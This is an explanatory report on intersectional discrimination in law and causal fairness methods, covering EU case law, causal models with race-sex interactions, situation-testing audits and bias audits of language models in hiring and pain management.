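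A narrow category can also limit who receives a remedy. In a case against the pharmaceutical company Travenol, the court found extensive racial discrimination but awarded back pay only to Black women. It had refused to let two Black women represent Black men because it thought their interests might conflict.

In Crenshaw's accident analogy, requiring a Black woman to show whether race or sex caused her injury is like refusing to call an ambulance until someone identifies the driver. This is a good argument for compensating a person before anyone has worked out the separate causes, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to repair the predictor and needs to know which effects to remove.

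### Multiple and intersectional discrimination in law

Legal writers distinguish several ways someone can face discrimination on two grounds. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* uses "multiple discrimination" when a non-white woman suffers discrimination as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person, and "intersectional discrimination" when she suffers it as a non-white woman. Howard calls the separate kind "additive" and notes that some writers use "multiple" for both kinds, which causes much confusion.

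Howard's example of intersectional discrimination is an employer who will not hire young women because they may take maternity leave. The employer hires young men and older women, so it can point to young employees and female employees if someone accuses it of age or sex discrimination. (A counterfactual test would catch this employer by changing either attribute alone, provided the other stayed fixed.)

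Álvarez and Ruggieri's statement that non-discrimination law recognizes only multiple discrimination is too broad. Crenshaw cites a 1980 American decision, *Jefferies*, as holding that employment law protects Black women. The statement was closer to the truth for EU law until 2023, mainly because of a 2016 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice in a pension case.

Parris had worked for Trinity College Dublin since 1972 and had lived with his male partner for over 30 years. The college's pension scheme would pay a surviving spouse or civil partner only if the employee had married or entered the partnership before turning 60. Parris entered a civil partnership in Britain in 2009, at 63, and Ireland recognized it only in 2011.

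The Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, partly because the rule also affected heterosexual couples. It also held that EU law allowed the age limit. It then concluded that the two grounds could not produce discrimination together if neither did so alone. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Kokott, had concluded the opposite, arguing that the Court had to consider the combination for its judgment to "reflect real life".

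A causal model makes the disagreement easier to see. The Court's comparison resembles an attribute swap, in which a heterosexual employee who marries after 60 also loses the benefit. But a heterosexual man in such a long relationship could have married decades earlier. If changing Parris's orientation also changes when he could marry, he probably gets the benefit. He probably also gets it if he is gay but ten years younger, since he would have been about 55 when Ireland recognized civil partnerships. On this model, the rule fails the separate tests for orientation and age, so detecting the problem doesn't require a merged attribute. This doesn't settle whether the law should adopt such a model. The Court also relied on member states' freedom to decide when to recognize same-sex relationships.

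Howard argued in September 2024 that the Court should revisit the judgment. By then the Court had considered combinations of attributes in other cases without using the word "intersectional". In one, it took account of sex as well as orientation by comparing the punishment of a gay policeman with the punishments for heterosexual and lesbian acts. But it had treated six cases about Islamic headscarves at work purely as questions of religion or belief, although race and sex may also have played a part.

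The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 goes further by expressly including "intersectional discrimination" in its definition of discrimination, according to the text from the Council of the EU. This is discrimination that combines sex with one or more other grounds, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Courts may consider the combination when they choose a comparator, assess whether a practice is proportionate, and set compensation or penalties. According to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*, the directive came into force on 6 June 2023, and member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law.

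So EU law does recognize intersectional discrimination, at least in pay disputes where sex is one of the grounds. The definition would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age with sexual orientation. The directive also does not require employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. An employer that records only sex cannot estimate a causal model for combinations of race and sex, whether or not the two attributes are merged, so a worker may be entitled to bring a claim that the employer's data cannot support.

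Álvarez and Ruggieri add some evidence that the legal distinction matters in practice, since their tests for multiple discrimination missed cases that their intersectional test found.

### Causal readings of intersectionality

Some social scientists had trouble drawing testable predictions from the literature on intersectionality. In response, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) argue in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* that some of its characteristic claims can be read causally, and that causal graphs can express the effects of belonging to intersecting categories clearly enough for researchers to test them.

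Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" is a natural candidate. One way to test it is to compute the interaction from the four group averages:

interaction = non-white women − white women − non-white men + white men.

When only the combination causes the 4-point gap in test scores, the calculation gives 46 − 50 − 50 + 50 = −4. For the other three explanations in the same table, it gives 0. It requires knowing which groups share a race and which share a sex. A yes/no mark doesn't record this, so this causal reading is a reason to use separate attributes that can interact.

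The result also depends on whether the analyst measures effects as differences or as ratios. Suppose an employer promotes 40 percent of white men, 20 percent of white women, 20 percent of Black men and 10 percent of Black women. Measured as differences, race and sex each lower the rate by 20 points, which predicts a rate of zero for Black women. Their actual disadvantage is therefore smaller than the sum of the two effects. Measured as ratios, race and sex each halve the rate, which predicts the actual 10 percent, so there is no interaction. Black women have the lowest promotion rate in both cases, so a test that finds no interaction does not show that they suffer no combined harm.

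Gasdaglis and Madva list other interpretations of intersectionality, which concern the nature of social categories, oppression, experience or the limits of anti-discrimination law. They also worry about turning intersectionality into a general hypothesis in any one field. If "Black woman" is a social category in its own right and cannot be separated into race and sex, a merged node may represent it better than two causes and an interaction. This view is close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that causal graphs separate things that belong together.

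Crenshaw's cases are hard to fit into a model with only the merged category. Moore needed to show that she shared a disadvantage with white women, while the women at General Motors needed to show that theirs was different. A model with separate effects of race and sex, and an interaction between them, can represent both situations. A merged attribute can too if it has a category for every combination of race and sex, but the analyst has to look up which categories share a race or a sex to tell which situation applies.

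## Keeping the attributes separate in the causal model

An analyst can avoid merging race and sex into one attribute by giving each its own node in the causal graph, adding their interaction to the equations, and setting both at once to compute a counterfactual.

*See Me, Believe Me* (2024) studied wording in medical records that casts doubt on patients. The researchers merged race, gender and age into a single variable marking anyone likely to face marginalization on at least one of the three. Their causal search still linked dismissive terms to patients not being believed, but it no longer showed which attributes contributed.

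### Equations with an interaction

The ranking method of Yang and colleagues is the most fully developed version of this approach. Each equation has a term for every sensitive attribute and a product term for every pair. For a score Y, a mediator X, sex S and race R, the equation is

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂S + b₃R + b₄SR + e.

If S is 1 for women and R is 1 for non-white people, the product SR is 1 only for non-white women, so b₄ measures the interaction. The mediator's equation has the same form.

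When attributes are categories, an analyst can rewrite this equation with one merged attribute, as Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich acknowledge in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (2021), the revision of their 2020 paper. Separate attributes are useful when a mediator needs different rules for race and sex, or when an attribute is a number. For example, age can stay in years, and the analyst can ask what someone's record would be if they were a 45-year-old Black woman.

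### A worked example with one mediator

Suppose a moving company scores job applicants partly on how many kilograms they can lift, and the causal model is

lifting = 60 − 20S − 10R − 4SR + e₁

score = 40 + 0.5 × lifting − 4S − 6R − 2SR + e₂.

A non-white woman lifts 36 kilograms and scores 49. The first equation predicts 26 kilograms for her, so e₁ is 10. The second predicts a score of 46 for someone of her race and sex who lifts 36, so e₂ is 3.

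Her score as a white man depends on whether the company considers lifting a legitimate basis for hiring. If it does, the analyst holds her lifting at 36 kilograms, and her score becomes 40 + 18 + 3 = 61. If it doesn't, the analyst first computes how much she would lift as a white man, which is 70 kilograms, and her score becomes 40 + 35 + 3 = 78.

The 2021 version adds a formula for a mediator that is legitimate for only one attribute. If the company accepts the effect of sex on lifting but not the effect of race, the analyst changes only race in the first equation and finds that the woman would lift 50 kilograms if she were white. The analyst then changes both attributes in the second equation, which gives 40 + 25 + 3 = 68.

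If lifting can also change, the interactions account for 4 of the 29 points she would gain as a white man, 2 directly and 2 through lifting. Adding the gains from changing race and sex separately would count those 4 points twice.

### When the reference group matters

Yang and colleagues rank people by the score each would have had in one reference group, and call the choice of that group "essentially arbitrary". The choice is arbitrary in their simplest models, but not when a mediator is legitimate for one attribute and the attributes interact.

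A white man who lifts 60 kilograms and scores 67 has e₁ = 0 and e₂ = −3. The table compares him with the woman above.

| Treatment of lifting | Both as white men | Both as non-white women |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with race and sex | Woman 78, man 67 | Woman 49, man 38 |
| Held fixed | Woman 61, man 67 | Woman 49, man 55 |
| Changes with race only | Woman 68, man 67 | Woman 49, man 50 |

In the first row she leads by 11 points whichever group is the reference, and in the second she trails by 6. In the last row, who ranks higher depends on the reference group. The company has accepted the effect of sex on lifting, but the model contains two such effects, because women lift 20 kilograms less than men among white applicants and 24 less among non-white applicants. The reference race determines which effect is used. An employer that accepts a mediator for only one attribute therefore has to justify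 the reference group as well.

Yang and colleagues note that averaging each person's scores over all the groups would also give a fair ranking. Guldogan and colleagues similarly average over attribute values for their ranges of predictions, but they leave for future work the version that includes legitimate causal paths.

### Tests on simulated applicants, defendants and patients

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated applicants to a moving company and on 4,162 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data. They ranked applicants from highest score to lowest, and defendants from lowest risk score to highest, as if choosing whom to release or support first. The table shows each group's share of the data and of the original top ranks (the top 50, 100 and 200 applicants, and the top 500, 1,000 and 1,500 defendants).

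| Group | Applicants | Top applicants | Defendants | Top defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 62–64% | 25% | 33–38% |
| Black men | 23% | 27–28% | 59% | 46–49% |
| White women | 23% | 6% | 6% | 7–8% |
| Black women | 14% | 3–9% | 10% | 8–10% |

For the moving company, the correction held lifting fixed. In the corrected ranking, white men's share of the top ranks was just over their share of the applicants, while Black men's share of the top ranks was about 1.5 times their share of the applicants. This is odd, because race does not affect lifting in the simulation. A correction that removed exactly the direct effect of race should select Black and white men at about the same rate, so the fitted model may have removed too much. The simulation is also a weak test of the method's main feature, since the published causal weights include no interaction between race and sex.

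The researchers measured the loss from fair selection as the percentage by which the selected group's total original score fell below that of the top group under the original ranking. For the moving company, the loss was 3 to 4 percent in the 2020 paper and at most 1 percent in the 2021 version. A quota that selected Black and white applicants in proportion to their numbers produced a loss of at most 1 percent in both. This measure treats the original score as the standard, although the method is meant to correct that score's bias.

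In one variant, Black applicants lifted slightly more than white ones but still suffered direct discrimination, and the loss was 2 to 10 percent. In another, only 5 percent of the applicants were white women and 5 percent Black women. The loss was 1 to 5 percent, but the correction reordered people within these small groups. After the researchers shifted all scores to be non-negative, the lowest-scoring white woman in the top 50 had about half the original score of the highest-scoring white woman left out. A third variant, in the 2021 paper, added age as a numerical attribute for 10,000 applicants. The original ranking selected far fewer people from about age 50 on, and the corrected ranking largely removed that drop with a loss of at most 1 percent.

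For COMPAS, the mediator was the number of prior arrests. The loss was 3 to 8 percent when prior arrests were held fixed and 3 to 10 percent when they changed with race and sex, although the 2020 paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 4 percent. When prior arrests could change, the corrected top 500 contained only Black defendants, but selection rates in the top 1,000 and 1,500 were close to proportional.

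The form of the equations probably contributed to that result. COMPAS scores are whole numbers with a minimum, and many defendants may share the lowest one. Moving white defendants to the reference group of Black women adds points to their scores, so a white defendant with the lowest score ends up with a higher score than every Black woman who also had the lowest, even if the minimum hides how low each person's risk is. An equation that only adds an error term does not account for this minimum.

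The third dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), covers 15,675 Americans. The score counted medical visits and nights in hospital, and the ranking was used to choose people for extra help. White women had the highest selection rate and Black women the lowest. The correction made the rates more even and substantially raised the rate for Black women, but the loss was 13.6 to 18.8 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to the scores, which run from 0 to 500 and fall sharply after the top 20 people.

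The MEPS model gives each group its own curve relating age to use of care. A person keeps their age and residual but moves to the reference group's curve. This raised the average age of the Black men in the top 50 from 46 to 55 and lowered that of the white women from 71 to 66. Because the curves differ in shape, choosing another reference group could change how people of different ages rank, which is a second exception to the claim that the choice of reference group is arbitrary.

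An institution may want to train a ranking program on corrected records and then use it on new people. The table shows average precision, a measure of how well the top of the program's ranking matches the target, with and without the same correction to the new people's records.

| Dataset and treatment of the mediator | New records unchanged | New records corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Moving company, lifting changes | 27% | 91% |
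| Moving company, lifting held fixed | 68% | 83% |
| COMPAS, prior arrests change | 50% | 74% |
| COMPAS, prior arrests held fixed | 58% | 79% |

Programs trained and tested on uncorrected records scored 77 percent for the moving company and 63 percent for COMPAS. Training on corrected data alone is therefore not enough.

### Whether attributes interact depends on the scale

An interaction can appear when an analyst measures effects as differences and vanish when the analyst uses ratios, as with the promotion rates of Black women. Suppose white men average 40 on a test, being a woman multiplies the score by 0.9, and being non-white multiplies it by 0.95. Non-white women then average 40 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 34.2. Subtracting the separate losses of 4 and 2 points would give 34, so an additive equation needs an interaction term of +0.2.

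An analyst who includes the interaction gets all four group averages right on either scale, but the choice of scale can still change the counterfactuals for individuals. A non-white woman who scores 38.2 is 4 points, or about 11.7 percent, above her group's average. As a white man, she would score 44 under an additive equation and 44.7 under a multiplicative one. The spread of scores in each group can help the analyst choose between the equations, since a multiplicative model predicts a narrower spread where the average is lower. But the spread cannot show whether this woman would have stayed 4 points or 11.7 percent above the average.

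Yes-or-no decisions raise the same problem, because analysts usually model them with a curve that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) built a causal model of loan decisions with separate nodes for gender and race and product terms between them. They generated datasets of 10,000 people with different kinds of discrimination. In the "multiple" kind, gender and race have separate effects, and in the "intersectional" kind only the product matters. Common measures of gaps between subgroups were higher for the first kind and could not be used to distinguish the two.

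Their definitions do not quite match these datasets. They define an interaction by adding and subtracting probabilities, but they model the decision by adding effects and then converting the sum to a probability with a logistic curve. Suppose the resulting approval rates are 88 percent for white men, 73 percent for white women and for Black men, and 50 percent for Black women. The effects of race and sex add up without any interaction before the conversion, but the probabilities show an interaction of 50 − 73 − 73 + 88 = −8 percentage points.

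Kanubala and Valera also define purely intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no overall gap between men and women or between races. A penalty for Black women alone does not meet this definition. If it lowers their approval rate by 20 points and the four groups are equally large, women as a whole fall 10 points behind men. The definition fits a crossed pattern like the one in Ceragioli and Primiero's hypothetical loans. Researchers who use these labels therefore need to state which scale and which averages they mean.

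Health research has its own terms for this. The review *Intersectionality-based quantitative health research and sex/gender sensitivity* (2019) found that studies of interaction on the multiplicative scale mostly used regression, with product terms or a separate analysis for each group. *Understanding unequal ageing* (2020) uses "multiplicative" for any interaction term, even in a linear equation where effects add. It also reports emerging evidence that health differs greatly between groups such as 55-year-old working-class Black women and 25-year-old middle-class white men, mostly because separate disadvantages add up.

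### When one attribute affects another

With separate nodes, the model can also represent the influence of one sensitive attribute on another. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (Mhasawade and Chunara, 2021) considers attributes of a place or society that shape attributes of individuals. In its main example, the socioeconomic status of a neighborhood affects how much racial discrimination a resident perceives, and both affect a health outcome such as smoking. Mhasawade and Chunara want a prediction to match the one a person would have received had the attributes at both levels taken advantaged values.

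Suppose a health risk score is

risk = 20 + 4N + 6D + e,

where N is 1 for a poor neighborhood and D is 1 for someone who has experienced racial discrimination. Correcting only for D removes 6 points from some residents' scores, but residents of poor neighborhoods still score 4 points too high. Those who have not experienced discrimination get no correction at all. If living in a poor neighborhood also raises the chance of discrimination by 30 percentage points, its full average effect is 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8 points. An analyst who changes N alone has to let D respond.

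Mhasawade and Chunara estimate the effects along the paths they consider unfair and subtract them from the prediction. In ten simulations with 2,000 people each, correcting only for the individual attribute left an average difference of 0.7 to 0.9 between actual and counterfactual predictions, while correcting for both levels brought it close to zero. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 91.5 percent.

The difference also stayed at 0.7 to 0.9 when they corrected for both attributes but left out the arrow between them. This is surprising because a joint change sets both attributes directly, so the arrow should not affect it. The two versions probably counted different paths as unfair. Another problem is that the printed correction subtracts the same amount from everyone, which by itself leaves the gaps between people unchanged. In the example above, it should subtract 4N + 6D, which depends on each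 person's own attributes.

They also predicted income from census data on 48,842 people, with nationality as the higher-level attribute and sex and marital status as individual ones. Accuracy was 78.87 percent when they corrected for sex alone and 77.92 percent when they corrected for all three attributes. When they corrected for only one level, the distribution of predictions still differed from the fair model's.

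The method assumes linear equations, a known graph and no arrows from individual attributes to the higher-level one. The last condition rules out average neighborhood income, because each resident's income is part of the average, which would create a cycle in the graph. Measures of a neighborhood's socioeconomic status often use residents' incomes too, so the main example comes close to violating this condition. The condition fails in a segregated city, where race affects where people live.

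*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) studies how attributes affect one another in programs that generate images from text. The researchers change one attribute, such as gender, and measure how others, such as race, change in the images. This can show that requesting one kind of person also changes other attributes of the people who appear. The method measures the effect of one attribute on another, not how attributes interact in their effects on an outcome.

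### Counterfactuals about treatment

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, keep several attributes but ask what would have happened to a patient without treatment, not what would have happened if an attribute had changed. They doubt that anyone can establish the assumptions behind counterfactuals about race or gender, and a hospital using a risk score needs to know who will become seriously ill without treatment.

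Treatment can distort a score's recorded miss rate. Suppose 100 patients in one group would become seriously ill without treatment, and the score flags 60 of them. Its true miss rate is 40 percent. The hospital treats half of the flagged patients, which prevents serious illness in all of them. The records then show 70 seriously ill patients, of whom the score missed 40, or 57 percent. If the hospital treated nobody in another group with the same true miss rate, the recorded rate for that group would be 40 percent. The score would look less accurate for the first group only because the hospital treated some of its patients.

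Wastvedt and colleagues correct this by weighting untreated patients. A flagged patient in the example had a 50 percent chance of going untreated, so each untreated flagged patient counts twice. The estimate becomes 40 missed out of 100. They calculate the rates of missed cases and false alarms for every combination of attributes, then take the average, the maximum and the variance of the differences between pairs of groups. Suppose five of six groups have the same miss rate and the sixth group's rate is 30 points higher. Only 5 of the 15 pairs differ, so the average difference is 10 points and the maximum is 30.

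They applied these measures to a COVID-19 risk score that a health system in the American Midwest had used to decide which patients to transfer to special hospitals. The data covered 3,519 patients in six groups, defined by two age bands and three racial categories. With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and the maximum indicated unfairness. The differences were mostly between older and younger patients, with some racial differences within each age band. There were too few younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for their miss rate.

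The variance passed the test, but passing is weak evidence of fairness. A variance is in squared units, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows the differences to have a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 32 percentage points. In simulations with little unfairness, the estimates were also too high in small samples.

This framework needs no causal graph of race and age and has no equations in which they could interact. It needs a good model of who receives treatment, untreated patients in every group, and no unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and outcome. But equal error rates do not show that a particular Black patient would have received the same score if white, so a hospital could pass this test with a score that violates the 2017 definition.

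### What the separate model still needs

Methods that change race and sex depend on more of the graph. Yang and colleagues assume that nothing in the model causes the sensitive attributes, and that no unrecorded factor affects both a mediator and the score. Each additional mediator is another place where such a factor can distort the estimates. Yang and colleagues also assume that no mediator causes another, so an analyst cannot simply add education and income to the moving-company model if education affects income.

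The data have to record every attribute for the same people, and combinations of attributes that few people share remain a problem. The analyst also has to decide which attributes belong in the model. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) argues that researchers should choose the labels relevant to the task instead of using every available one. It also warns against treating racism and sexism as the same harm under different names. A product term can show that Black women lose more points than the separate effects predict, but researchers still have to find out why.

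Yang and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to reduce the correction, for instance by declaring a mediator legitimate. This is a sensible default when the institution making the declaration also benefits from it. It does not help with mistakes in the causal graph, which can make the correction too large as easily as too small.

Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, uses a causal graph whose nodes are clusters of variables, so the analyst does not need to know every arrow within a cluster. The method aims at interventional fairness, which compares the results across a population when the attributes are set to different values. Kusner and colleagues rejected this kind of comparison as too weak to protect individuals.

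## Auditing a classifier for several attributes

An auditor often has only a record of a classifier's past decisions, and has to find out whether it treated someone worse because of race, sex or both. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* describes a procedure for this and applies it to law school admissions. A plain counterfactual test found 5 cases among non-white women when race and sex each had to change the decision separately, and 113 when the two attributes were merged, though much of that gap comes from how the two versions count cases.

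### Counterfactual situation testing step by step

Situation testing gathers evidence of discrimination by comparing how an institution treats similar people from two groups. Álvarez and Ruggieri add a causal model to it. Their procedure starts with one complainant, such as a woman who applied to a bank for a loan.

1. Use the causal model to compute what her record would have been if she were a man.
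2. Among the women in the bank's records, find the k whose records are most similar to her actual record. They are the control group.
3. Among the men, find the k whose records are most similar to her counterfactual record. They are the test group.
4. Subtract the test group's rejection rate from the control group's. A difference above a chosen tolerance, which Álvarez and Ruggieri set at zero, counts as potential discrimination.
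5. Compute a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes the tolerance, the result is statistically significant.

The auditor measures how similar two people are by dividing their difference in each numerical feature by that feature's range, then averaging the results. If salaries span 100,000 and account balances span 40,000, two people who differ by 5,000 in salary and 2,000 in balance are 0.05 apart. A categorical feature counts as a difference of 0 if the two people match and 1 if they do not. The auditor leaves the sensitive attribute out of the calculation.

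Ordinary situation testing skips step 1 and looks for men whose records are similar to the woman's actual record, so it makes the same comparison as an attribute swap. Álvarez and Ruggieri tried both versions on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, using a model in which being a woman lowers salary and savings. With k = 15, the ordinary version flagged 55 of the 1,712 women and the causal version flagged 288.

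### One interval by hand

The auditor can also add the complainant to her control group and her counterfactual to the test group, so each group has n = k + 1 people. For one woman in the loan data, the bank rejected 8 of the 16 people in the control group and none of the 16 in the test group. The rejection rates are p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0, a difference of 0.5.

The lower end of the one-sided 95 percent interval is

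(p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ].

The square root is √(0.25 / 16) = 0.125, and 1.645 × 0.125 is about 0.21. The interval therefore starts at 0.29 and has no upper limit. It excludes zero, so the result is significant.

This formula fails when rejection rates are extreme. If the bank rejected all 16 women and none of the 16 men, both terms under the root would be zero and the interval would start at exactly 1, even though 32 people are too few to justify that certainty. Álvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods that work better for small samples.

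### Passing counterfactual fairness and failing this test

Counterfactual fairness compares the complainant's decision with her counterpart's, while situation testing compares the groups around them. The two tests can disagree when someone is close to the cut-off.

The artificial bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000. With k = 15 and the complainants and counterparts included, situation testing flagged 420 women. The plain counterfactual test flagged 376 of them, each rejected as a woman but accepted as a man. For the other 44, the control groups averaged about 227,000 on the bank's scale and the test groups about 260,000. The control groups had scores on both sides of the cut-off, so the bank rejected about a third of their members, but it accepted everyone in the test groups.

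The test groups include the counterparts. If the bank had rejected any of these 44 women, the plain test would have flagged her too, so all 44 must have received their loans, including the woman in the worked example. Her result is evidence that the bank's rule treats women like her worse than men like her counterpart, which could matter to a regulator. But it is odd to call her case individual discrimination, because she lost nothing.

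The tests can also disagree about people who were worse off. Álvarez and Ruggieri prove that a classifier can reject both the complainant and her male counterpart while accepting many of the men most like him. The plain test would not detect a problem, because the counterpart's score falls just short of acceptance.

The test can also find no significant difference when a person's counterpart gets a different decision. For another woman in the loan data, the bank rejected all 16 people in the control group and 15 of the 16 in the test group, accepting only her counterpart. The difference is 0.06 and the interval starts at −0.04, so the result is not significant. But because the researchers knew the true causal model and the bank's rule involved no chance, her counterpart's approval is better evidence about her than the rejection of the 15 other men.

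The interval measures whether a result is typical of similar people. It does not account for errors in the causal model, which could move the counterpart to the other side of the cut-off.

### The law school audit

For their audit of two attributes, Álvarez and Ruggieri used the 21,790 applicants in the law school survey. About 1,830 of them, or 8.4 percent, were non-white women. The graph and equations came from the 2017 experiment. The admission rule was their own invention, based on the median grades and test scores of students entering Yale:

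admit if 0.6 × GPA + 0.4 × LSAT > 20.8.

The rule admits 505 people. Despite the weights, it depends almost entirely on the LSAT, because LSAT scores go up to 48 in these data and GPAs only to 4. An applicant with a perfect GPA needs an LSAT score above 46, and one with a GPA of 3.0 needs a score above 47.5.

The table shows how many people each test flagged. The last column is ordinary situation testing, which uses no causal model.

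| What has to change the result | Plain counterfactual test | Causal situation testing (k = 15) | Ordinary situation testing (k = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, among non-white applicants | 231 | 256 | 33 |
| Sex, among women | 56 | 78 | 77 |
| Race and sex, each separately, among non-white women | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| The merged attribute, among non-white women | 113 | 130 | 14 |

The 113 cases are 6.2 percent of the non-white women. Álvarez and Ruggieri had expected the merged attribute to produce fewer cases than the separate tests, if anything. They take the result as support for legal scholars who want courts to recognize intersectional discrimination in its own right.

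### Why 113 against 5 does not prove an interaction

The separate tests set a very demanding standard, because they count a non-white woman only if changing her race alone and changing her sex alone would each get her admitted. The sex test flagged 56 women of all races, so the combined count could not have exceeded 56, however the rule treated non-white women. The standard also leaves out applicants like the college applicant who scored 17 and would get in only if both attributes were changed.

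Race also had a much larger effect than sex. This is unsurprising because the rule depends mostly on the LSAT and, in the 2017 model, sex had almost no effect on LSAT scores. Situation testing with the merged attribute flagged 122 non-white women whom at least one of the separate tests had not flagged. The table gives the average rejection rates in their control and test groups.

| Attribute changed | Control group | Test group |
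|---|---|---|
| Sex | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Merged attribute | 93% | 1% |

Most of these women seem to have failed the separate standard because changing their sex made no difference. Álvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that race dominates, and say this is why lawyers advise complainants to concentrate on their strongest ground.

The missing comparison is a count of non-white women for whom changing *either* attribute would be enough, but the published averages give a minimum. The difference for race averaged about 0.70 across the 122 women, and no woman's difference can exceed 1, so at least 85 of them must have had a positive difference. The eight women whom both separate tests flagged also qualify. So at least 93 of the 130 women flagged with the merged attribute would also have been flagged if changing either attribute had been enough.

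The number of non-white women flagged by the plain counterfactual test can be estimated only roughly. Women made up 52 percent of the non-white applicants. If they also made up 52 percent of the 231 people flagged for race, the test would have flagged about 120 non-white women, slightly more than the 113 flagged with the merged attribute.

The two tests also used different equations. For the merged test, Álvarez and Ruggieri refitted the GPA and LSAT equations with a single indicator for non-white women. This treats white women, white men and non-white men as one group, and the test group can include people from all three. A non-white woman's counterfactual scores can therefore differ from those in the race test even if race and sex do not interact.

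Ordinary situation testing offers a rough check because it has no equations to refit. With k = 250, it flagged 24 non-white women under the separate standard and 29 with the merged attribute, while the causal version flagged 40 and 199, respectively. Most of the gap therefore appears only when the counterfactuals come from causal equations. But the ordinary version also ignores the effect of race on test scores, so it misses many cases of every kind.

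The choice of k matters too. Raising it from 15 to 250 increased the number of women flagged in the test for sex from 78 to 493. A larger k adds less similar people to each group, and if k were large enough, the test would compare all women with all men.

A better comparison would use one set of equations throughout, with separate effects for race and sex and an interaction between them. The auditor would compute four decisions for each non-white woman: one for her actual attributes, one with a different race, one with a different sex, and one with both different. The auditor could then count the women who would get in with a different race, with a different sex, with either change alone, or only with both changes.

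As in the college example, a cut-off can make both changes necessary even without an interaction, so the auditor would have to examine the scores as well as the decisions.

The audit supports the narrower conclusion that a court that required non-white women to prove race discrimination and sex discrimination separately would turn away nearly all of these complainants, including many with a good case on race alone.

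### Testing a whole set of decisions

An auditor can examine a lender's decisions in general without starting from individual complaints. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, first adjust everyone's record to remove the effect of the sensitive attributes. One method subtracts the group's average from each person's value and adds the overall average. In the entrance-test model X = A + U, this gives everyone with the same background U the same adjusted score.

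If people with the same adjusted record have different chances of approval depending on their group, the decisions are not counterfactually fair. Chen and colleagues prove that equal chances for people with the same adjusted record are equivalent to counterfactual fairness if the background variables are independent of the sensitive attributes and have the same effect on the record in every group. Under these assumptions, an ordinary statistical test can check for counterfactual fairness. A second method of adjustment, based on percentiles, needs only each person's rank to stay the same.

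They applied the test to 203,656 loan applications to a company that uses phone data to lend to young professionals. They merged sex and age into one attribute with four values, one for each combination. The table shows the estimated chance of approval for applicants whose adjusted records were average.

| Age group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than 28 | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| Older | 94.8% | 94.6% |

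The test firmly rejected counterfactual fairness. Women had an advantage of 2.5 percentage points among younger applicants and 0.2 points among older ones, an interaction of 2.3 points.

With so many applications, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps is more useful than the test result. Chen and colleagues also point out that the original decision-maker may have had information that the researchers lacked. If that information differed between groups, it could explain some of the gaps.

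### Attribute-swap audits of language models

Most auditors of language models use the attribute swap. If they write a version of the prompt for every combination of attributes, they can measure each attribute's effect and the interactions between attributes without a causal graph, because they decide which version the model receives.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did this for eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the severity from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name. Young and Matthews compared each identity with a white man who had the same case, using the same random seed for both.

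The larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, on six cases written for the audit and 50 written by clinicians. At the usual 5 percent level, about 69 of its 1,386 comparisons would look significant by chance, but none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in severity ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

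These results also limit the size of any interaction. For Black women, the interaction combines three differences from white men, so if each difference is at most 0.25 points, the interaction is at most 0.75 points.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the white man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

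A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical system chose a different action in 8.7 percent of repeated pairs, and in 17.9 percent when the decision concerned caution with controlled substances. If swapping race changes 10 percent of a model's answers, an auditor needs to know how often they change without the swap before calling the result bias.

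An older audit shows how reporting each attribute separately can hide an interaction between them. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's race and sex to about 361,000 invented résumés and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores relative to white men with similar résumés.

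| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Overall, Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than white applicants. But Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men, while Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women. The interaction is 0.379 − 0.223 + 0.303 = 0.459 points. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can matter near a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man's chance of being hired would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a similar white man's, and a Black woman's would be 1.7 points higher.

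*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) also combined race and gender. It audited 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of résumés per model to test for racial gaps. It reported the racial and gender gaps separately, so a pattern like the one in GPT-3.5's scores could have gone unnoticed. The only model from 2023, a version of GPT-3.5, called back white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or one that favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points.

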